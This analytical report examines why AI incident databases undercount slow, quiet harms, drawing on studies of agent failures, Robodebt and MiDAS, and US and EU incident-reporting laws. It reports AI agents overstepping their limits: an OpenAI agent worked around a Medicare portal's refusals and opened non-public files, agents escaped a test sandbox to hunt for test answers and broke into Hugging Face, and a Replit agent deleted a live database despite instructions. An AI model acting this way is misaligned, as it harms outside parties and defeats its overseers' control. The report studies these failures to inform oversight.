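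The two databases probably share many of their sources, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. If newspapers ignore a type of failure, both databases are likely to miss it.

### Harm without an event

The databases mostly define an incident as an event. The AI Incident Database requires an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) requires a "sudden" event that "becomes public". Proposals for official reporting systems use similar language. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes incidents as events that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have done so.

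Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They point out that harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear in either database, because no single event causes them. If people gradually lose the ability to think critically because they rely on chatbots, for example, the harm has no specific date. AIAAIC's definition of an incident also excludes failures that stay secret, so its incident count cannot show how many of these there are.

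Environmental harm shows a similar gap. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which rates the severity of cases in the AI Incident Database, at one point listed only one case with more than negligible direct environmental damage. Harm from electricity use would be spread over years and many data centres, so it would be absent from the database even if it were large. The low count therefore may not mean that AI does little environmental damage.

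The OECD's broader definition covers a "circumstance or series of events" as well as a single event, so it would include eleven months of wrong bills. But the monitor's software starts from groups of news articles, which means the broader definition helps only if a journalist has already reported the failure.

Defining incidents as events is useful because editors can check whether a particular car hit a particular person, and researchers can count such cases. A claim that chatbots are making teenagers lonelier needs different evidence, such as a survey with a comparison group. The definition becomes a problem when people assume that a list of incidents covers all harms.

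Slow harms enter the public record when they end in a sudden event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fourteen-year-old boy who formed a relationship with a chatbot character over several months and then died by suicide. The paper classifies the harm as loss of life and notes that such a relationship can end in harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold. Other children may have formed similar attachments and suffered less visible harm, but their cases are much less likely to become public.

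### What researchers think is missing

Richards and colleagues examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, along with 4,743 related reports, and concluded that the collection was neither complete nor representative. News outlets prefer surprising or controversial cases, may overlook some groups of victims, and are likely to miss harms that nobody has yet investigated or learned to describe. Contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that do make the news, and almost all of the articles they submit are in English.

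The companies involved add little to the record. Since 2023, the database's editors have labelled official responses from the organisations that built or used the system. Richards and colleagues found that only 5 of the 163 reports with this label met the database's definition of a response. Even those lacked the technical detail another developer would need to avoid the same mistake. Li and colleagues suggest that companies have little incentive to publish problems they find during development and testing, and that employees may hide their use of AI at work. Employees who hide their use of an agent are unlikely to report its mistakes.

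Richards and colleagues also warn against using the number of reports about an incident as a measure of media attention. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles when new ones were no longer interesting or when time ran out. This weakens the finding that automated-vehicle incidents had about twice as many reports each as deepfake incidents, because contributors may have searched harder for articles about crashes.

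The study by Jiao and colleagues covers 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. All the information came from third parties such as journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms. None of the reports included a child's own account, and there was no compulsory channel for reporting such incidents. The researchers think the record undercounts emotional dependency and subtle persuasion, because these develop in private and rarely produce anything to report.

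However, they classified 79 incidents as addiction or compulsive use, slightly more than the 69 they classified as self-harm, so gradual psychological harm does sometimes become public. A collection of public incidents cannot show how much of it stays hidden. It is reasonable to infer from how the databases work that slow harms are missing, but these studies did not measure the gap.

### What the databases contain

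Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, reported in a 2022 volume from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that 24% of the database's incidents involved physical health and safety. More than half involved harm to social and political systems, psychology or civil liberties, so salience bias does not simply mean that physical accidents crowd out everything else. McGregor was concerned that established safeguards, such as laboratory tests and independent certification, were ready to deal only with the physical 24%.

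In Agarwal and Nene's count, Tesla appeared most often as the user of the AI system, but it accounted for only 39 of 657 incidents, or 6%. Facebook had 36, and the robotaxi company Cruise had 12. Tesla's first place is weak evidence about the overall balance between vehicle and digital incidents, because a few companies account for many of the vehicle incidents, while the digital ones are spread across a great many organisations. Many of the Tesla cases also involved driver assistance, so they are of little use for judging robotaxis. In the AIAAIC repository, the automotive sector had 9.5% of incidents, less than half the share of media, entertainment, sport and the arts.

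Automated vehicles still made up only about 8% of the AI Incident Database in early 2025. The most recent count, by the documentation software company Paligo, covers 1,406 incidents up to March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Most AI harm comes from software, not robots, 1,400 incidents show*, 49% of these incidents involved purely software systems, nearly twice the share of all physical systems combined, including vehicles, weapons, cameras and medical devices.

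Physical systems therefore account for roughly a quarter of the incidents, close to McGregor's 24%, but the two figures measure different things. A physical system such as a surveillance camera can lead to a wrongful arrest without injuring anyone, and software such as a chatbot can contribute to a death. Paligo's figures are approximate because it used keywords to classify incidents that lacked labels.

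A current figure for the share of incidents involving physical harm is harder to find. MIT's AI Risk Repository now uses language models to classify the whole database, but its main scheme sorts incidents by type of risk and has no category for physical harm. The researchers added a separate severity scale to fill the gap, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. They have barely begun to check the models' labels against human judgement, and the pilot study in MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) used only ten incidents.

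The broad trend would hold even if many incidents were misclassified. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*. Between 2021 and 2025, the share involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose each year. The share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell, although the number of such incidents could still have grown. Many robotaxi crashes and agent errors would belong in that category, so both may make up a smaller share of the record as the share of deepfakes grows.

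### Vehicles or sudden events?

Vehicle failures can be overrepresented in a database even if they make up a small share of it. Suppose AI systems caused 1,000 vehicle failures and 99,000 digital failures, and a database recorded 8 of the first and 92 of the second. Vehicle failures would make up only 8% of the database, but each would have been almost nine times as likely to be recorded as a digital failure. The databases show that vehicle failures don't dominate the record, but they can't show whether those failures are overrepresented, because nobody knows the real proportions.

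Vehicle incidents may be more likely than AI agent failures to enter the public record. The AI Incident Database can include them even if nobody is injured. Its *Autonomous vehicle systems* lists a Waymo car that killed a cat in San Francisco and cars that passed stopped school buses. An agent that lost a small business a few hundred dollars would probably not get an entry. But most reported robotaxi crashes don't get one either, so involving a vehicle is not enough to get an incident listed.

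The evidence for a bias toward sudden events is stronger, because the bias appears among both physical and digital failures. A fatal robotaxi crash is almost certain to make the news, but even the regulator may not find out about a robotaxi that blocks a lane at night. When students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, the case entered the database with reports on the parents, police and politicians who responded. The database may never include a credit model that slowly penalises certain neighbourhoods.

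A gradual harm can still enter the record if it falls heavily on someone who can describe it. Richards and colleagues cite a French interior decorator who sent $850,000 to scammers posing as the actor Brad Pitt. The fraud lasted 18 months, longer than the hypothetical billing error, but it had one victim, a large loss and a story that newspapers would print. The billing agent, by contrast, took an average of $16.50 from each of 8,000 people. Most quiet agent errors would probably lack a victim like the decorator, whether or not they did more harm in total.

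## What is known about the quiet failures of AI agents, and how large are they?

Researchers have documented dozens of cases of AI agents doing harm without anybody attacking them. Nobody has measured how often this happens or how much total harm it does, so the claim that quiet failures do more harm than robotaxi crashes is still a guess. The evidence is better on why some failures go unnoticed and how long they take to find.

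### Why nobody notices

A wrong answer can look like a right one. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip, although the airline had no such policy. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) points out that nobody had set up a check that could tell these answers from correct ones.

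Both systems were chatbots, and both errors were found because someone had a reason to check. The other side's lawyers tried to find the cases, and the passenger wanted his money. When an agent writes a wrong figure into a ledger, there may be nobody with a reason to check it.

An agent can also complete its task and cause harm along the way. The person who set the task usually reads the result, not the log of every step. The best-documented example is an OpenAI agent that opened non-public files on an Australian government website while researching health spending.

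Some losses are too small for anyone to pursue, like the $1.50 a month in the hypothetical billing error. There seems to be no well-documented case of an AI agent causing such a loss. This is only weak evidence that such losses are rare, because few people go to court or to a newspaper over $1.50.

In other cases the harm comes later. Code with a security hole can work normally for years until an attacker finds the hole, and by then it may be hard to tell whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Researchers have observed agents writing such code in laboratory tests, where it could not hurt anyone.

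Many of these failures go unnoticed only because nobody checks for them. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known check would have caught if someone had installed it. For example, a program that looked up every citation in a legal database would have caught the invented cases. A loss of $1.50 is different because the customers who bear it cannot recalculate a sample of bills to find it, though the company easily could.

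### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it retrieved unpublished data, read parts of internal program files and settings, and obtained a list of files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

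Australia's defence minister told reporters that the portal held aggregated statistics and no individual medical histories or claims, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent opens the files | 0 |
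| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff begin to examine the email | 84 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials know | 92 |
| September 24 | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The prime minister dated the access to June 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The documents put it at around 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States, so the two dates are compatible.

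OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to tell the government. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because OpenAI already knew about the incident during the second. By comparison, Waymo told federal regulators about the Santa Monica collision on the day it happened.

The government had not noticed the incident either. OpenAI found it by going back over billions of agent runs from training and testing. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). If the company's own account is right, it could have avoided much of the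 54-day delay.

It is not clear how many similar incidents remain undiscovered. Infobae reported at least four cases in which OpenAI agents accessed Australian government sites. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same committee that, after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, his company searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian sites. A search that finds nothing is much better evidence than an absence of complaints, although here the company was checking its own product.

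The Medicare incident got a lot of attention after the government announced it. The prime minister called it unacceptable, and the government set up a task force, although no patient is known to have been harmed. Some of the attention was justified, because the agent had worked around the portal's refusals and might do the same on a site with more sensitive data. Still, a failure that stays quiet for three months can later get far more attention than its direct harm warrants.

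### How many known failures were silent?

Bajaj collected 36 publicly documented failures of AI systems from court papers, regulatory filings, research, company reports and the press. In 19 of them, or 53%, no monitoring alert went off, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

The proportion depended heavily on the kind of failure:

| Kind of failure | Cases | Silent | Median time to detection |
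|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and other infrastructure | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
| Links between the model and other software | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and legal compliance | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Changes in the model's behaviour | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Tests and measurements | 5 | 5 | 30 days |

Bajaj classed a case as a failure of tests and measurements when the system that should have raised the alarm was itself at fault, so the five failures in that group are silent by definition. Of the other 31 failures, 14 (45%) were silent.

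A "silent" failure also did not necessarily last long. Bajaj defines it as one discovered weeks or months later, but gives a median detection time of 72 hours for the 36 cases. These cannot both be right, because if 19 of the 36 failures had taken weeks to find, the median would be weeks too. In practice, the label seems to mean only that no alert went off.

One person chose and labelled the cases. A second engineer sorted 20 of them by kind of failure and agreed every time, but this did not test whether the failures were silent. The collection also goes well beyond agents. It includes an error by a Waymo car and the British Post Office's Horizon system, accounting software whose faults led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches.

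The larger problem is that the 36 include only failures that someone found and documented. Failures that nobody has noticed are missing, which makes the silent share too low. Minor failures that set off an alert and engineers fixed the same afternoon are also missing, because they rarely reach a court or a newspaper, and this makes the share too high. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 53% cannot be applied to AI failures in general.

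### Failures without an attacker

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection focused on agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and legal records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

| How the event came to light | Records | With actual harm |
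|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an attacker in the agent registry are the closest to this report's subject, but fewer than half involved AI agents in the usual sense. The published counts imply that 44 involved physical machines acting autonomously and 38 involved agents built on generative AI. In the other ten, the system did not take the harmful action itself.

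A failure can be easy to notice even when no attacker is involved. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. Of the 92 failures, 87 did actual harm, which suggests that most entered the registry because somebody had noticed the damage. People have much less reason to report near misses, such as an agent almost deleting a database.

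Kumar and colleagues don't calculate failure rates from the registry because they don't know how many agents were running or how many tasks those agents did. The count of failures is also unreliable, because it depends on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 75 came from a single security research website, and none of those involved actual harm. Leaving that website out raises the share of records with actual harm from 24% to 31%. Each record also counts once, whether the event affected one person or thousands.

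Kumar and colleagues' raw figures can mislead readers about how much danger autonomy adds. Actual harm occurred in 8% of the records about AI assistants and in 54% of those about fully autonomous systems, but most of the records about assistants come from researchers looking for flaws, whose work rarely harms anyone. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry so that each group had the same mix of sources, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

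The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every case, an attacker has planted instructions in material that the agent reads, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database during ordinary work. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives them an interest in showing that agents need more testing, though anyone can check the test cases.

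### Silent failures in code

Researchers can calculate failure rates in laboratory studies because they decide how many tasks to run. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave seven agent systems the same 150 programming tasks, which involved writing secure code or repairing a known security hole. Of the 1,050 attempts, 1,030 produced usable results.

Bai and colleagues first checked whether the code ran and passed the ordinary tests. Automated tools then searched the passing code for security problems and flagged 252 cases. After reviewing these by hand, the researchers confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5% of the 1,030 attempts. In 39 of the 170, the agent had made a relevant attempt to fix the problem but had left a plausible way to attack the code.

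In one task, a program built a system command from outside text, which could let an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length limit and renamed some variables, but left the dangerous command in place. The ordinary tests used only harmless text, so the code passed them.

In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a necessary protection, and in 36 it added one that an attacker could get around. In the other 52, it introduced a new security hole. Bai and colleagues rated 22 of the failures as critical.

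The 16.5% is not an estimate of how often agents write insecure code at work, because all the tasks concerned security and, after the first round, the researchers chose tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures. All seven systems also used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The failures clustered on certain tasks, so a different set of tasks could have given a very different percentage. On 26 of the 150 tasks, at least three systems made the same kind of error, and these account for 107 of the 170 failures.

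The figure could also be too low, even for these tasks. The tools can miss security holes. The 1,030 attempts include any that failed the ordinary tests, and those failures were not silent, so the share among code that passed would be higher.

Some of the systems had a second agent to review the first one's work, and in the confirmed cases it rarely raised the security problem. This is limited evidence against using agents as reviewers, because a problem that the reviewer caught and the system fixed would not be among the 170. The study shows that reviewers miss some security holes, but not what share they miss.

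### Estimating hidden harm in chatbots

Researchers have estimated the size of at least one mostly hidden problem, but it concerns chatbots, not agents. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots responded poorly in about 4 million of the 12 million conversations US users had with them about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2025.

The estimate multiplies three inputs:

| Input | Value | Main assumptions |
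|---|---|---|
| US users of all chatbots in a week | From 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025 | About 18% of ChatGPT's users are in the US, and its share of web traffic equals its share of chatbot users |
| Share of users who have such a conversation in a week | 0.15% | OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT in October 2025 holds for every chatbot and every month |
| Share of conversations with a poor response | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October | OpenAI's test results apply to real conversations and to other companies' chatbots |

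For example, an average of 154 million weekly users over 2025, multiplied by 0.15% and by 52 weeks, gives about 12 million conversations. This assumes each affected user had one such conversation a week. The true number is higher if some people had several, but a conversation that lasted more than a week would count more than once. People who use two chatbots may also be counted twice.

The share of poor responses is the weakest input to the estimate. OpenAI measured it on conversations it described as "challenging", and a chatbot probably does better in ordinary ones. If its failure rate in ordinary conversations were a fifth as high, the estimate would fall from 4 million to 800,000. Most of the estimate comes from the first seven months of 2025, when the assumed failure rate was 60%, so an error in that rate would change the total much more than an error in the later ones. The estimate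 could also be too low, because chatbots that play a character are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users, so they may do worse than ChatGPT.

Mengesha and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of two either way, giving a range of 2 million to 8 million. They call that factor a rough estimate, and the difference between challenging and ordinary conversations could by itself put the true number outside the range.

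They also searched the AI Incident Database and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six were about individual people's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were about researchers testing chatbots, and three described a general problem. The database lists reported stories, while the estimate counts conversations regardless of what happened afterwards, so the ratio of one entry to every 330,000 conversations does not measure how many cases the database missed.

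A single entry can also describe thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate that the 12 entries described about 10,000 to 110,000 instances of harm. The 4 million is 36 to 400 times as many. Even this comparison is shaky, because nearly all of those instances come from two of the general entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

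Neither number measures how much serious harm the database misses. For that, we would need to know how many people hurt themselves partly because of what a chatbot told them. Many of the 4 million conversations may have made no difference to the user, and some of the other 8 million may have helped someone.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two government scandals show how long an automated error can continue even when its victims notice it. Both involved systems that applied fixed rules, not AI agents.

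Australia's government began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, but benefits depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The averaging made it look as though she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, so the government told her she had been overpaid. She then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

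Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging would not comply with the law, according to the 2023 report of the royal commission into the scheme. Complaints were widespread by early 2017, but the government kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The royal commission also heard from families of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

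Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies in claims and could accuse people of fraud without staff reviewing the case. It sent them questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalties could reach four times the amount in dispute, and the state could take them from wages and tax refunds. The agency stopped making these automatic findings in 2015. In December 2016 it published a review of 22,427 of them, which found that 93% were wrong.

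The people who received the letters noticed these errors, but each of them saw a single disputed debt, and only the agencies could see that the same rule had produced thousands. An official who assumes the computer is right will treat every complaint as a separate case of someone trying to avoid paying. Anyone looking for quiet failures of agents should therefore examine complaints that companies have already rejected, as well as harm that nobody has reported.

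The two cases do not show that AI agents are doing similar damage now. People know about them because they were exceptional, and they were easier to investigate because a fixed rule makes the same mistake every time. An agent may treat two identical claims differently, which would make its errors harder to recognise as a pattern but might also stop one mistake from affecting everybody.

### Do quiet failures do more harm than crashes?

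The total harm from agents' quiet errors in a year is the number of tasks they do, multiplied by the share of tasks with a harmful error that nobody detects, multiplied by the average cost of such an error. There are no reliable figures for any of the three. The ranges below are assumptions, and each covers a factor of 100:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
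| Share with an undetected harmful error | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average cost per error | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| Total harm a year | $100,000 | $100 million | $100 billion |

The highest total is a million times the lowest. For comparison, companies reported 1,021 automated-vehicle crashes in the United States for 2025. If those crashes cost between $10,000 and $200,000 each on average, the total was between about $10 million and $200 million. Depending on the assumptions, agents' quiet errors could do a hundredth as much harm as the crashes or 500 times as much.

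The extreme totals are unlikely, because all three inputs would have to be at the same end of their ranges. Suppose each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, errors in the three inputs are independent, and a value ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. The total then has a 95% chance of being between about $2 million and $5 billion. The top of that range is nearly 3,000 times the bottom, and Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the range spans more than a factor of 100. By that standard, the range is too wide for anyone to claim to know which harm is larger.

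The 16.5% figure from the coding experiment may be too high to use as the error rate for all of an agent's work. It comes from difficult security tasks, and most of that work may be much easier, such as sorting email. Using 16.5% would raise the middle total from $100 million to $16.5 billion.

The cost per error is just as hard to estimate. The Robodebt claims averaged about A$4,000 each, far above the $100 at the top of the range. If even a small share of agents' errors cost that much, those errors could account for most of the harm.

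The calculation also leaves out the mistakes people would have made if they had done the work. If an agent makes a harmful error in 0.1% of tasks and a clerk would have made one in 0.2%, using the agent prevents harm, even though its errors add up to $100 million. Researchers have made that comparison for Waymo's robotaxis, but agents do many kinds of work, and each kind would need its own human benchmark.

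A fairly small audit could reduce some of the uncertainty. With 10 billion tasks and an average cost of $10 per harmful error, agents' errors do more than $100 million of harm only if the harmful error rate is above 0.1%. If auditors checked 3,000 randomly chosen tasks and found no harmful errors, the zero-event bound would put the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The auditors would need access to many companies' records and would have to be able to recognise errors.

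An auditor would learn very little about rare and expensive errors from such a sample. Suppose one task in a million has an error that costs $100,000. Over 10 billion tasks, these errors would cost $1 billion, ten times the middle total. An auditor who checked 3,000 tasks would have a 99.7% chance of finding none of them, and would have to check about three million for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

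## Has attention to visible failures drawn regulators and AI laboratories away from quiet ones?

Visible failures could get far more attention than they deserve without drawing any away from quiet ones. Evidence of displacement would be work on quiet failures that stopped, shrank or never started because a visible failure used up the money, staff or time. Rules would also count as evidence if lawmakers wrote them with a visible failure in mind and left out quiet harm.

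A fall in the share of attention given to quiet failures does not by itself show that attention has been drawn away from them. Suppose an AI regulator has ten inspectors, four of whom look for quiet failures. After a dramatic incident, the legislature pays for five more inspectors and assigns them all to similar incidents. The share working on quiet failures falls from 40% to 27%, but the same four inspectors are still looking for them. If the regulator had instead moved two of the four to the dramatic incident, the share would have fallen to 20%, and attention would have been displaced.

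### Where the two compete

Vehicle regulators and AI regulators mostly have separate budgets. Fees on AI developers fund New York's new AI office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. In California, developers report critical AI incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Neither office would gain inspectors if NHTSA ended all its robotaxi investigations.

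Visible and quiet failures are more likely to compete for attention where one body handles both. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. His office also enforces consumer law, so the same lawyers might otherwise pursue a utility that overcharges its customers. On August 10, 2026, state officials answered questions about the break-in at a legislative hearing on privacy and consumer protection, according to Mission Local. Legislators could have used that time to examine quiet failures such as billing errors.

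But nobody seems to have recorded which cases or bills had to wait. The break-in may also have led legislators to commit time and money they would never have given to billing errors. Visible and quiet failures compete for attention in principle, but there is no evidence yet of how much work on quiet failures was lost as a result.

### What the reporting laws leave out

The text of a law is easier to check than a regulator's priorities. The EU has two relevant legal duties to report AI incidents, and California and New York have one each.

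*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to report serious incidents. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

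California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover "frontier developers". In California, these are developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a report in four situations:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and death or injury results.
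- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York uses the same definition, as does an Illinois law, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

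| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Which harms | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
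| Who receives the report | National authorities, or the EU AI Office for some systems | EU AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Does the public see it? | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No duty to publish each report; yearly report on AI safety |
| Applies from | December 2027 or August 2028, in practice | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
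| Billing error reportable? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | No | No |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the 72-hour deadline as one of the main differences between the two American laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, reports under both laws need only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it happened during the developer's internal use of the model.

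Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect a week earlier postponed much of the Act's high-risk regime, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amending text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), moves the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It does not explicitly postpone Article 73, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and no system legally counts as high-risk until the defining rules apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also gives the later dates for incident reporting.

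The hypothetical billing error would fall outside all four duties. In Europe, the Act does not class billing as a high-risk use, and an overcharge of €1.50 a month is hardly serious harm to property. The developer of the underlying model has its own duty under Article 55, but it would probably never hear about the error, and the harm would be too small to report anyway.

In California and New York, the utility would not have to report anything, because it is not a frontier developer. Even if a frontier developer ran the billing itself, the $132,000 overcharge would be about one 7,600th of the $1 billion damage threshold. The agent would have to overcharge about 61 million accounts for eleven months to reach that threshold. Even then, a misread tariff might not count, because the law's definition of catastrophe covers only models that help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomously commit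 cyberattacks or serious crimes, or evade control.

The deadlines would not help either. In Europe the 15 days start when the provider or user of the system becomes aware of the incident, and in California when the developer discovers it, so an error could go unnoticed for eleven months without anyone missing a deadline.

Reporting rules are much stricter for robotaxis, whatever the reason. A robotaxi company must tell NHTSA about a $1,500 dent if its car hit something, and the public can read the report. California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into another company.

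### Did visible failures shape these laws?

The laws leave out most quiet harm, but attention to visible failures does not seem to be the reason. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, ten months before the Hugging Face break-in. The law's opening findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, which in 2025 were mostly fears about the future. Neither a robotaxi crash nor a billing error would be reportable under the law. If a bias shaped SB 53, it was probably closer to what Slovic called dread, the fear of hazards that could kill many people at once, than to a focus on recent events.

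Politics mattered too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 only after its author softened it to overcome industry opposition, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The article also says that lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies. A duty to report every billing error would have burdened almost every company, including small ones.

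One reasonable defence of the narrow scope is that consumer law and utility regulators already deal with overcharging. But a hundred utilities could each refund their customers without anyone noticing that the same kind of agent had caused all the overcharging.

The EU's AI Act is harder to explain by salience. It covers breaches of fundamental rights, which can be gradual and invisible to their victims. If a credit-scoring system quietly discriminates by ethnicity, its provider will have to report the problem once it establishes a probable link between the system and the discrimination, even without an accident. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, although Mengesha and colleagues note that it does not specify how to analyse the data. European lawmakers therefore did consider slow harm, but they later postponed the rules that would reveal it.

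### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents had carried out the attack. They had left a closed test environment and were apparently looking for the answers to a test of their hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena say the financial harm was limited and nobody was physically injured. The agents also got into accounts at other companies, according to Wired and Reuters articles collected by the AI Incident Database.

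If people cared only about physical accidents, they should have ignored this. They responded more strongly than to almost any robotaxi crash:

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| By July 22 | A member of Congress calls for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents |
| Late July | Anthropic and Meta disclose similar escapes by their own agents |
| August 10 | California officials answer questions at a legislative hearing |
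| By August 18 | OpenAI has paused some work on its most advanced models, slowed some training and widened its monitoring |
| August 22 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, publish an investigation |
| September 4 | Lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois call for an industry safety pact |
| November 18 | California proposes new standards and continuing oversight for AI developers |

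Fortune (2026) quoted the congressman, Greg Casar of Texas. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* covers OpenAI's pause and its proposal to California, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* covers the other companies' disclosures, and KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) covers the lawmakers' appeal. The last entry is from Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

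Although the break-in was digital, it resembled a crash in that it happened within days, had a named victim and culprit, and was easy to retell. The response is therefore evidence against the idea that people simply pay more attention to physical harm than to digital harm, and it is what we would expect if they respond to sudden, dramatic events of any kind.

The incident also deserved attention for a better reason than its drama, because a company had tried and failed to confine its agents, and they then attacked an outsider without instructions. That is important evidence about what more capable agents might do, even if this attack did little damage. As with Three Mile Island, the small direct harm does not prove that people overreacted.

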